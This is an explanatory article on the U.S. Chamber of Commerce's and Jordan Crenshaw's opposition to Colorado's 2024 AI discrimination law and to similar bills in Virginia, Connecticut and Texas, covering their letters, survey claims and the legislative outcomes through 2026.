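# Jordan Crenshaw and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on Colorado's AI Act and similar state bills

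## Colorado's 2024 law and the Chamber's request for a veto

Jordan Crenshaw is Senior Vice President of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the technology policy arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce ("the Chamber"), the national business federation. Since 2024 the Chamber has opposed or tried to narrow state laws on using artificial intelligence in decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters. One of its first targets was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which in May 2024 became the first broad state law of this kind. Lawmakers delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

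Crenshaw runs C_TEC's policy team day to day and manages the Chamber's privacy working group of nearly 300 companies and trade associations, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's staff biography, *Jordan Crenshaw*. Crenshaw earlier led the Chamber's telecommunications and e-commerce committee, and before that practiced law. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce are separate from the U.S. Chamber, and Chamber of Progress is an unrelated technology trade group.

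The Chamber's position on AI rules goes back to a commission it created under two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. The commission held five field hearings and heard 87 witnesses, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it published its report in March 2023. The R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward* lists the five principles the commission proposed for regulators. The first two are to evaluate whether existing law applies, and to fill gaps in it without overreach. The Chamber calls this combination a gap-filling approach. A legislator worried about hiring software would first check what employment discrimination law already forbids, and would write new rules only for what it doesn't cover.

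The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* names as a top priority policies to "both enforce existing and craft new laws and rules." The commission therefore did not treat existing law as sufficient. Under its approach, whether a given bill is justified depends on whether there is a gap in existing law and how well the bill fits it.

### What SB 24-205 required

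Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored the bill. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that it aimed to reduce discrimination against people who apply for a job, a loan, housing or other services when an AI system influences the outcome.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) uses three definitions to set its scope. A *consequential decision* is one that materially affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A *high-risk AI system* makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making it, meaning that its output assists the decision and can change the result. *Algorithmic discrimination* is unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability,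 that results from the use of an AI system.

From February 1, 2026, the act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A *developer* builds or substantially modifies a system, and a *deployer* uses a high-risk system. A business that followed the act's specific requirements would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove otherwise in an enforcement action.

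The law mostly required developers to disclose information. They had to summarize the training data for deployers, describe the system's known limitations and explain how they had tested it for discrimination. They also had to publish a statement about their high-risk systems, and to notify the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

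Deployers had heavier duties. They had to run a risk management program and, at least once a year, complete an impact assessment documenting a system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards. They also had to notify people before the decision. Anyone who received an adverse decision had a right to learn the main reasons, correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

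Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and it gave individuals no right to sue. A business had a defense if it found and fixed a violation itself and complied with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys a tool that ranks résumés, and interviews only the applicants near the top. The tool is high-risk under the act because its ranking feeds into the decision and can change who gets a job. The vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. The company must assess the tool every year and tell applicants that it is using the tool. It must also tell rejected applicants how much the ranking contributed to the decision, what type of data the tool processed and where the data came from. If the company discovers that the tool has unlawfully screened out older applicants,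 it has 90 days to inform the attorney general. Applicants cannot sue under the act, but they keep any claims they have under other laws.

If the company had 30 employees, it could have been exempt from the risk management program, the impact assessment and annual review, and the website statement, because the law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees. To qualify, the company could not train the system on its own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to give applicants any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It would still have had to use reasonable care, provide the notices, reasons and appeal, and report to the attorney general.

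### The letter of May 7, 2024

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Governor Jared Polis on May 7, a week after sending a letter on a similar Connecticut bill. It asked him to veto SB 24-205 "should it come before you"; the House had not yet held its final vote. Michael Richards, then a senior director at C_TEC, signed the letter. Crenshaw's name does not appear on it.

Richards first argued that the legislature had rushed the bill through without adequately assessing its effects. The bill did move quickly: the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official bill page, records its introduction on April 10 and final passage on May 8, four weeks later. The Senate replaced the whole text on May 2. That version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination to include any use of AI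 that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment. The final act required that the use *result* in such treatment. This change partly addressed an objection from Modugno (2024), who had testified for the Denver Metro Chamber that the bill could apply to a business even where no discrimination had happened. It also shows that a central definition was still unsettled in the last week.

Like business groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, asked for more time. It urged senators to consult consumer and worker advocates before they moved the bill, but its reason was nearly the opposite of the Chamber's. Colorado had drawn on Connecticut's bill, and CDT pointed out that the Connecticut working group behind it had four members from AI companies and their trade groups and none from unions or civil rights organizations. CDT added that key parts of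 the Colorado text followed model legislation from Workday, a maker of human resources software, almost word for word. Colorado drafted its bill quickly, but industry had already had considerable influence on the template. Businesses would also have had more than 20 months after the bill was signed before the first duties took effect.

Richards mainly objected that nobody had comprehensively analyzed gaps in existing law before the bill was introduced. Richards did not supply that analysis either, and named no Colorado or federal statute in the letter that already did what the bill would do. Colorado planned to study the law after passing it. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, from the software industry association SIIA, described a coming task force that would analyze the law's impact and recommend changes.

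Existing law does cover much of the harm. The act's definition of discrimination covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, which depends on other statutes. CDT told the Senate committee that civil rights protections in employment, education and housing generally apply to any decision that an impermissible factor influenced. Federal employment law also covers unintentional bias, and has allowed claims over neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. An employer whose purchased software screens out applicants by race could face such a claim even without an AI statute. Chamber of Progress (2024) concluded that Colorado should strengthen its civil rights code, which covers discrimination both online and offline, rather than regulate AI systems through a separate statute.

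CDT stressed that consumers and workers often do not know that a company is using AI to evaluate them, so they cannot use their existing rights to challenge its decisions. SB 24-205 addressed this by requiring advance notice and a statement of reasons. It also required impact assessments, which were meant to catch problems before anyone lost a job or an apartment because of them. The gap in existing law varies by field. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons when they turn down an applicant, while rejected job applicants usually get no explanation. A proper gap analysis might therefore have led to a narrower bill, perhaps one centered on notice in hiring and housing, but it is very unlikely to have led to no bill at all. The drafters had also addressed some of the overlap with existing law by counting insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing rules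 on algorithms, and banks if their regulators imposed equivalent requirements.

CDT also worried about overlap, specifically that a "reasonable care" standard with a presumption in the company's favor could undercut stricter civil rights law. The final act limited the presumption to cases brought by the attorney general and preserved every other legal claim. It also adopted CDT's proposed wording on how to deliver notices almost verbatim. CDT did not get the private right to sue or the independent auditors it wanted.

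The letter's warning about existing technology is weaker. Richards wrote that the bill could harm useful AI tools already in use, and mentioned spam filters as a long-established type. The act explicitly excluded spam filters, spell-checkers, spreadsheets, calculators and antivirus software unless a business used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one. The letter also cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, but that forecast covers all AI and doesn't measure what a Colorado rule on hiring or lending would cost.

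Small firms were the letter's main example of who would suffer. Richards argued that the bill could keep them from using tools that help them compete with larger rivals. The letter did not mention the relief for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but the House was still amending the bill on May 7 and 8, so it is fairer to compare his argument with the text that reached Polis. In that text, the relief removed the most expensive paperwork for the smallest users. A company with 60 employees got only a general instruction that a risk program should be reasonable for the company's size. Developers got no exemption by size, so a three-person startup selling a tenant-screening tool had to provide the same documentation as a large vendor. Modugno had testified about startups without the money to comply, and the final text supports that concern better than it supports Richards's argument about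 small businesses as users of AI. Neither estimated the cost.

The Chamber's last argument was about the *patchwork*, its word for differing state laws that a business operating in several states must follow at once. In May 2024 this was largely a forecast, since no other state had a comparable statute, but it was a reasonable one because legislators elsewhere were working from similar drafts. To reduce the problem, the act accepted an impact assessment done for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope, and it let a company build its program on the NIST framework or an international standard. BSA (2024), the trade group for business software makers, praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses, its impact assessments and its enforcement by the attorney general alone. Instead of a veto, it asked Colorado to keep its text aligned with Connecticut's, which would limit the differences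 between state laws. The Chamber wanted a single federal framework, but Congress had not passed one.

### The small-business surveys

Three of the letter's claims rest on a survey that C_TEC commissioned from Teneo Research. Teneo surveyed 1,025 businesses online between June 15 and July 9, 2023, for the second edition of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business*. It counted any business with fewer than 250 employees as small, a much wider group than the group to which SB 24-205 gave relief.

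The letter overstated some of the survey's results. Richards wrote that nearly a quarter of small businesses "already leverage AI to increase their profitability." In the survey, 23% used an AI platform. AI users were 12 points more likely than non-users to see an increase in profit, but this correlation doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since growing firms may simply buy more software. Richards also wrote that 39% expected to use AI tools "within the next year," but Teneo had asked only whether businesses would use the technology "in the future."

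The letter's statement that a significant number of small companies were forgoing AI over legal or compliance concerns comes from a survey question asked only of businesses that did not use AI. Of these, 20% gave that reason, or about 15% of all the businesses surveyed. Four other reasons were more common: 39% did not see how AI would help, 38% did not know enough about it, 27% doubted the quality of the tools, and 25% worried about cost.

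52% of respondents agreed that complying with different rules on "privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state would expose them to higher compliance and litigation costs. The statement combined three subjects and included the harm in its wording, so agreement with it reveals little about AI laws in particular. Richards left out the less convenient finding that a plurality of respondents believed AI regulation would help their business. Most of the reported uses would also not have counted as high-risk, since the most common were marketing and communication with customers, which do not ordinarily determine whether someone gets a job or a loan.

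By 2025, when Virginia took up a similar bill, the Chamber was citing a far larger figure, saying that 98% of small businesses used AI-enabled tools. AI use did grow in between, but most of the increase comes from a change in what the Chamber counted. For the third edition of the Chamber's *Empowering Small Business* (2024), Teneo surveyed 1,100 businesses in June and July 2024, and 40% said they used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Teneo then showed respondents a list of everyday products, including search engines, mapping apps, smartphone cameras, streaming music and email with a spam blocker, and reached 98% by counting every business that used at least one.

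| Figure | Survey | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2023 | Businesses reporting use of an AI platform |
| 40% | 2024 | Businesses reporting use of generative AI |
| 98% | 2024 | Businesses using any listed product that is "in some way AI-enabled" |

The 98% figure is a fair measure of how far AI has spread into ordinary software, but it is nearly irrelevant as evidence about laws like Colorado's. A café that looks up directions on a phone is not making a consequential decision, so it would have had no obligations as a deployer.

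In the 2024 survey, Teneo described laws that would require disclosure, risk assessment, explanations and human oversight, roughly as SB 24-205 did, and 86% of owners said they would face some challenge in complying. Only 30% considered themselves very well prepared. The share of non-users who cited legal or compliance concerns had also risen, from 20% to 25%. These results support the Chamber's claim that small firms find such rules daunting, but not its headline claim that 86% said regulation "would harm their ability to grow." The question was about challenges in complying, and the answer options included merely staying informed about new requirements.

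### Polis signs, with reservations

The final votes were 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, and told lawmakers in a letter that he did so "with reservations," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He asked industry leaders and others to use the time before 2026 to "fine tune the provisions" so that the law would not hamper new technology in Colorado.

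Like the Chamber, he feared for an industry that he considered important to the state, and he thought that state-by-state regulation could stifle innovation and deter competition. Unlike Richards, he also said that the bill departed from usual practice by regulating the results of AI use "regardless of intent." This was only partly right. Discrimination law had covered some unintended effects for decades, and a discriminatory result would not by itself have breached the duty of care under SB 24-205. A business would have breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care against risks that it knew of or could have foreseen.

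In a post on the Chamber's website on June 10, Richards (2024) wrote that the signing statement "sounded more like a veto and a cautionary tale for other states." Richards quoted the governor's doubts at length, alongside similar remarks from the governors of Connecticut and California, and told state lawmakers to heed them before passing AI laws of their own. Richards's description of the statement's tone is defensible, but it omits that Polis had also acknowledged the importance of preventing discrimination and protecting consumers, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis could also have vetoed the bill, as the Chamber had asked, but he chose to sign it.

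## Virginia, Connecticut and Texas bills, 2024 to 2026

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), which Colorado had drawn on, died on May 7, 2024, the day the Chamber asked Polis to veto Colorado's bill. Over the next two years, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill that Crenshaw had opposed, and Texas lawmakers rewrote theirs to target only intentional discrimination. Connecticut eventually adopted disclosure rules for AI in employment.

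### Connecticut's first attempt

Connecticut State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, sponsored SB 2 to curb bias in AI systems. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 in April 2024, according to the Connecticut Business and Industry Association's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025).

On April 30 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the Connecticut House speaker, Matt Ritter, not to take up SB 2 that term and to commit to a more thorough review. Richards signed the letter and sent a copy to Governor Ned Lamont. The session ended on May 8, so a delay would have killed the bill for the year. The letter contains the same survey claims and economic forecast as the Colorado letter sent a week later. Richards objected to the bill's "vast scope" but did not discuss any of its provisions or name a Connecticut law that made it unnecessary.

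Lamont, a Democrat, had doubts before the Chamber wrote. Connecticut Public (2024) reported on April 25 that Maroney had narrowed the bill, but not enough to win over the governor. Ritter said the House was "stuck between him and the governor" and indicated he was open to calling a vote unless the administration openly threatened a veto. Lamont then made that threat, and the bill died without a House vote, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov’s veto threat*.

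Lamont's reasons were close to the Chamber's. He worried that the bill might stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2024). CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* reported that he preferred to work with a group of other states. The Chamber, however, wanted a single federal framework. Given the timing, the Chamber's letter may have strengthened his opposition but did not start it.

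### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's House Bill 2094, sponsored by the Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado, followed the general structure of Colorado's act. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), imposed the same main duties on developers and deployers, including reasonable care and impact assessments. Like Colorado's act, it allowed only the attorney general to enforce them.

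However, Virginia's bill covered far fewer systems than Colorado's act, which reached systems whose output could change a decision that a person made. Virginia's bill applied only if the output was the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that the business used it without human review or without meaningful consideration by a person.

Suppose a landlord with five employees bought software that scored rental applicants. If the software rejected low scorers automatically, both Virginia's bill and Colorado's act would have applied. If an employee seriously considered each score alongside the rest of the application, only Colorado's act would have applied.

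Virginia's bill also required less of the businesses it covered. Deployers had to assess a system before first using it and before significant updates, but not every year. They had to give a rejected person reasons and a chance to appeal only if the decision relied on personal data the person had not supplied directly. The bill had no equivalent of Colorado's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It went further in one respect, requiring developers of high-risk generative systems to make synthetic content identifiable. The law firm Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) noted that observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's act.

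Crenshaw signed two letters against the Virginia bill. In the first, dated January 27, 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged a House subcommittee not to pass it "as currently drafted." Crenshaw called Maldonado's goal laudable but wrote that, to the Chamber's knowledge, nobody had analyzed where Virginia law already applied and where it left gaps.

Three days later, Richards (2025) sent New Mexico lawmakers a letter about their House Bill 60 that repeated most of this text, including the complaint about the missing analysis. The main addition was an objection to that bill's private right to sue. The January letter therefore contained very little specific to Virginia, although the complaint may have been right about both states.

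In a second, more specific letter on February 19, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto the bill. The legislature finished passing it the next day, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025). Crenshaw made two claims that can be checked against the final text.

The first was that the bill "fails to harmonize" with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights statute. Crenshaw gave no example of a conflict, and the final text contains several provisions to prevent one. Like Colorado's act, the bill covers only *unlawful* treatment or impact. It names the Human Rights Act and rules out any obligation that would adversely affect people's rights under it. It also preserves all legal claims that existed before its effective date, so a company could comply with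 the bill and still face an ordinary discrimination suit.

The bill had some overlap with the Human Rights Act, since a biased hiring tool could have exposed an employer to both a claim under the Act and action by the attorney general. The bill also listed limited English proficiency as a protected trait, which the Act does not, although the word "unlawful" limited the effect of that addition. Neither the overlap nor the added trait amounts to a conflict, so Crenshaw's first claim is weak.

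The request for a more careful review had more merit, because the bill had a serious drafting problem that Crenshaw did not mention. It treated decisions about access to employment as consequential, but it protected "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting in an employment context. An employer could have argued that job applicants had no rights under the bill.

Crenshaw's second claim, that the bill offered no explicit relief for small businesses, unlike Virginia's consumer privacy law, is correct. The privacy law applies only to businesses that handle the personal data of large numbers of people, which excludes most small firms. HB 2094 had no threshold of any kind, so it lacked the relief Colorado gave many small deployers. A firm's size mattered only when the attorney general decided whether to offer it 45 days to fix a violation.

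The landlord in the example would therefore have had to write a risk management policy and an impact assessment if the software made the decisions alone, but not if an employee properly considered each application. Businesses of any size also had a defense if they found a violation themselves, fixed it and reported it within 45 days, and otherwise complied. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or up to $10,000 if willful. These provisions reduced the burden on small firms, but one that wanted full automation would have had the same duties as a large company.

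In his January letter, Crenshaw correctly reported a survey finding that nearly three-quarters of small businesses "actively using AI" said limiting access to AI would harm their growth. In his February letter, he incorrectly applied the finding to small businesses in general.

### Youngkin's veto

Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025, giving two reasons that matched Crenshaw's. He wrote in *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) that many laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and data use, and that the bill would put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large compliance departments.

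The rest of Youngkin's reasoning differed from Crenshaw's. He argued that a rigid framework could not keep up with AI, and that this one would cost Virginia jobs and investment. He also pointed to his 2024 executive order, which set safeguards for the state government's use of AI. He did not repeat the claim about the Human Rights Act, mention a patchwork of state laws or ask for an analysis of gaps. Youngkin objected to the regulatory framework itself, while Crenshaw had offered to help lawmakers develop a response after further review.

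His point about existing law has the same weakness as the Chamber's, since a rejected rental applicant may never learn that software made the decision. HB 2094 would have required the landlord to say so, at least when the software interacted with the applicant and no person meaningfully considered its output.

Some consumer advocates also opposed the bill, partly because of that last condition. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, called regulation of these decisions an urgent need but argued that the bill's loopholes and exemptions would have made it "almost meaningless in practice." The exemptions were long, covering many insurers, banks and health care providers that answer to other regulators. Narrowing the bill had reduced its support among consumer groups without winning over the Chamber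 or the governor.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, was more disappointed. In *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025), it called the veto unfortunate and said the bill would have to wait another year. On the same day, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's bills, which extended the state's defamation laws to AI-generated content. That bill is a good example of the gap-filling approach because it clarified that an existing law covered a new technology.

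HB 2094 had passed both chambers by narrow margins, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025* (2025), so supporters were far from the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The legislative tracker Plural Policy (2025) reported that the House sustained the veto on April 2.

### Texas drops the Colorado model

In Texas, the Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a bill similar to Colorado's. House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination and would have regulated how businesses and state agencies used AI. Before the session began, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* had compared an earlier draft to the approaches of California and Colorado and warned of high compliance costs.

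Capriglione replaced HB 1709 with House Bill 149, which kept the name but dropped most of the duties on private business. On March 26, two days after the Virginia veto, Czerniawski (2025) testified on HB 149 for the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, describing Virginia's bill as similar to HB 1709 and quoting Youngkin's warning about economic growth. A search found no statement by the Chamber or C_TEC on either Texas bill.

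Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids businesses to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal effect alone is not enough to prove intent. The law also restricts how government uses AI and creates a sandbox, a program in which companies can test AI systems with some legal protection. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* concluded that the bill used some of the same language as Colorado's act but had drastically different scope and obligations.

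HB 149 avoids Polis's complaint that Colorado's act regulated results regardless of intent, but it also does much less than that act. If a résumé-ranking tool screened out older applicants and nobody at the company intended this, the unequal results alone would not prove a violation of HB 149, although the applicants might have a claim under federal employment law. Intentional discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so on this point the law mostly gives the state another way to enforce an existing ban. It does not require private employers to tell applicants that they use such a tool.

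### Connecticut's second attempt

Maroney brought SB 2 back in 2025, and the committee version was broader than the bill that had failed. It covered decisions about jobs, education, housing, insurance, health care and other services, and required companies to assess the risk of discrimination and plan how to reduce it. In testimony summarized in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, called the bill "significantly more expansive" than the 2024 Senate version. She recommended a more targeted bill that borrowed from Colorado and Virginia.

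Connecticut officials disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Daniel O'Keefe, the commissioner of economic development, called the antidiscrimination provisions unnecessary and feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. He preferred to strengthen existing regulations, which was close to the Chamber's position. Tanya Hughes, who led the state's civil rights agency, strongly supported the bill and gave examples of unintended AI bias in hiring and other areas. Her testimony deserves particular weight because her agency handles discrimination complaints under existing law, and she still wanted new safeguards.

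Local business groups asked for less than the Chamber had in 2024. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association and the Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce supported the bill's economic development programs and wanted an exemption for small businesses.

In May 2025 a late-night deal narrowed the bill, and the Senate passed it 32 to 4. The compromise won bipartisan support, whereas the 2024 vote had split along party lines (CT Mirror, 2025). Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat, voted for it but said it had "a glaring hole" and would do little to protect minorities, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Lamont still thought the state's consumer protection laws were strong enough. The bill failed in the House because of his veto threat, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection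 of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025).

A search found no Chamber letter on the 2025 bill. Crenshaw (2025) did write to Lamont for the Chamber that month about a different bill, SB 1356, arguing that its changes to the state's privacy law would make Connecticut an outlier and hurt small businesses.

### Connecticut's 2026 law

The next year Maroney led a bill that Lamont was willing to sign. Senate Bill 5 passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). The bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), became Public Act 26-15 after Lamont approved it on May 27, 2026.

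The act covers many subjects, including social media, AI companions and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. But its rules on AI in decisions about people apply only to employment and are much lighter than those in SB 2. They impose no duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight noted that they don't require risk assessments or internal governance programs.

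| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Virginia HB 2094 | Texas HB 149 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed 2024, later replaced | Vetoed 2025 | Signed 2025 | Signed 2026 |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on intentional discrimination | Existing employment law applies |
| Impact assessment | At least yearly | Before use and significant updates | None | None |
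| Private employer must disclose AI use | Yes | Unclear for job applicants | No | Yes |
| Reasons after a rejection | Yes | In some cases | No | No |

The employment rules cover technology whose output meaningfully alters a decision such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. They exclude scheduling and productivity monitoring. For tools deployed from October 1, 2027, an employer must give the worker or applicant written notice before the decision. The notice must name the tool and explain its purpose, what personal data it uses, where the data comes from and how the tool assesses it. Developers must give employers the information needed for the notice, or can agree by contract to take over the employer's duties.

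The act also amends Connecticut's employment discrimination statute. From October 1, 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of an automated tool. Employers don't have to test their tools for bias, but the state's civil rights commission or a court may consider whether an employer did, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results.

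If a Hartford company uses a résumé-ranking tool, a rejected applicant will know from the company's notice which tool it was and what data it analyzed, but not how much the ranking counted. The act gives the applicant no right to appeal. An applicant who suspects age discrimination can still file a complaint under the existing statute. If the company fails to send the notice, only the attorney general can act. For violations through the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

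These rules fit the gap-filling approach better than any of the earlier bills. They clarify that existing discrimination law covers automated decisions, and they add a notice to workers and applicants. They are still incomplete, because a notice sent before a decision cannot explain a rejection, and they do nothing for people applying for housing or credit. They also lack an exemption for small employers, which was Crenshaw's best-supported objection in Virginia, although a notice costs much less than an impact assessment.

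*Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that Lamont had argued against state-by-state regulation in 2024. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) reports that when he announced the new law, he and the other officials behind it said the state had to act because the federal government had not. Crenshaw later used the law as an example of a narrower approach when commenting on Colorado's new rules.

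## How Colorado delayed and then replaced its law

Within a month of signing SB 24-205, Polis joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez in promising to revise it. In an open letter on June 13, 2024, they proposed focusing the law on the riskiest systems, and on developers rather than the smaller companies that use their software. Lawmakers took almost two years to agree on a replacement, which kept most of the rules on notice and appeal but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. In Denver, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce negotiated on behalf of businesses, while the U.S. Chamber asked federal officials to override laws like Colorado's.

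### The failed revision of 2025

A task force spent about a year looking for a compromise, but Rodriguez did not present his revision, Senate Bill 25-318, until the end of the 2025 session. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told a Senate committee on May 5 that the bill did not fix the law's problems. If lawmakers could not improve it in the time left, he wanted them to delay the law by a year.

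Weiser warned that the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they use AI in consequential decisions, and that developers should do any impact assessments, with an exemption for startups. His criticism carries more weight than an industry group's because he supported state oversight of AI and would have had to enforce the law.

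Rodriguez asked the committee to kill SB 25-318 that day. He had an amendment ready to delay the 2024 law until April 1, 2026, and a Republican senator had one to delay it until January 2027, but the committee considered neither, according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025). Hours later, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Democratic members of Congress asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027.

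The session ended that week without a delay. Rodriguez told reporters that he did not think a later date would have changed anything (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Later in May, CTA (2025), the trade group for consumer technology companies, urged Polis to call a special session and seek a delay until 2027.

### The August special session

Polis called lawmakers back on August 21, mainly to close a budget shortfall, and put the AI law on the agenda. In *Colorado's AI Act*, which favors the law, Simon counted four competing bills and cited an Axios Denver finding that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill.

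That bill, SB 25B-004, would have replaced the 2024 law with simpler disclosure rules and made developers and deployers *jointly and severally liable* for violations, which means a claimant could collect all the damages from either company, whatever its share of the fault. The vendor of a biased résumé-ranking tool, for example, could have owed the full damages even if the employer had caused most of the loss.

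The bill at first included safe harbors, conditions under which a company would escape this liability. Rodriguez also gave up a requirement to tell people the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision against them. By Sunday night, August 24, leading Democrats thought they had a deal. But Rodriguez had removed the safe harbors during the Senate debate, according to Simon, and the deal collapsed by Monday morning. He withdrew the liability amendment too late to save the deal.

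Rodriguez blamed technology companies. In *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*, Wilson quoted him telling the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached a compromise, and that "overnight, the tech industry decided" it would rather return to the 2024 law. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of that law, said big technology companies "did not want any liability." A policy director at BSA, the software trade group, replied only that the proposed deal "fell short."

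Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, gave a different account in the *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*. She said that her organization had worked in good faith toward a compromise, but that "certain groups" wanted a liability system that no other state had and that would raise legal risks for all businesses. This is hard to reconcile with Rodriguez's claim that only the technology industry had walked away. The removal of the safe harbors may explain part of the disagreement, since it could have led companies that had accepted the deal to reject it.

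Rodriguez then reduced his bill to a change in the law's effective date. The Senate passed it 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14, after the House first backed a delay until October, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). Polis signed SB 25B-004 on August 28, which moved the date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Simon took the outcome as proof of the law's resilience and thought wholesale changes were becoming practically impossible, but lawmakers made them within nine months.

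### The U.S. Chamber's case for federal rules

Neither Wilson nor Simon mentions the U.S. Chamber in describing the August talks. That autumn, the Chamber took its case against the Colorado law to Washington. On November 18, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) argued on the Chamber's website that Congress should set a single framework because a company operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's law. They accepted that states should keep enforcing their own consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws.

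The point about the strictest state is fair for a vendor that sells one product everywhere, but weaker for an employer, which could send Colorado's notices only to Colorado applicants. Crenshaw and Richards cited the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 to show the size of the patchwork. However, most bills never become law, and many deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes. The cost study they relied on reported that only four states had enacted a general AI framework.

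Crenshaw also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to preempt, or override, sweeping state AI laws. In November, Crenshaw (2025) made the request in an inquiry about obstacles to wireline broadband and gave SB 24-205 as an example. In December, Crenshaw (2025) repeated it almost word for word in a proceeding on wireless networks. He argued that broadband providers need AI to manage networks, find faults and serve customers, and that differing state laws could limit these uses and discourage investment.

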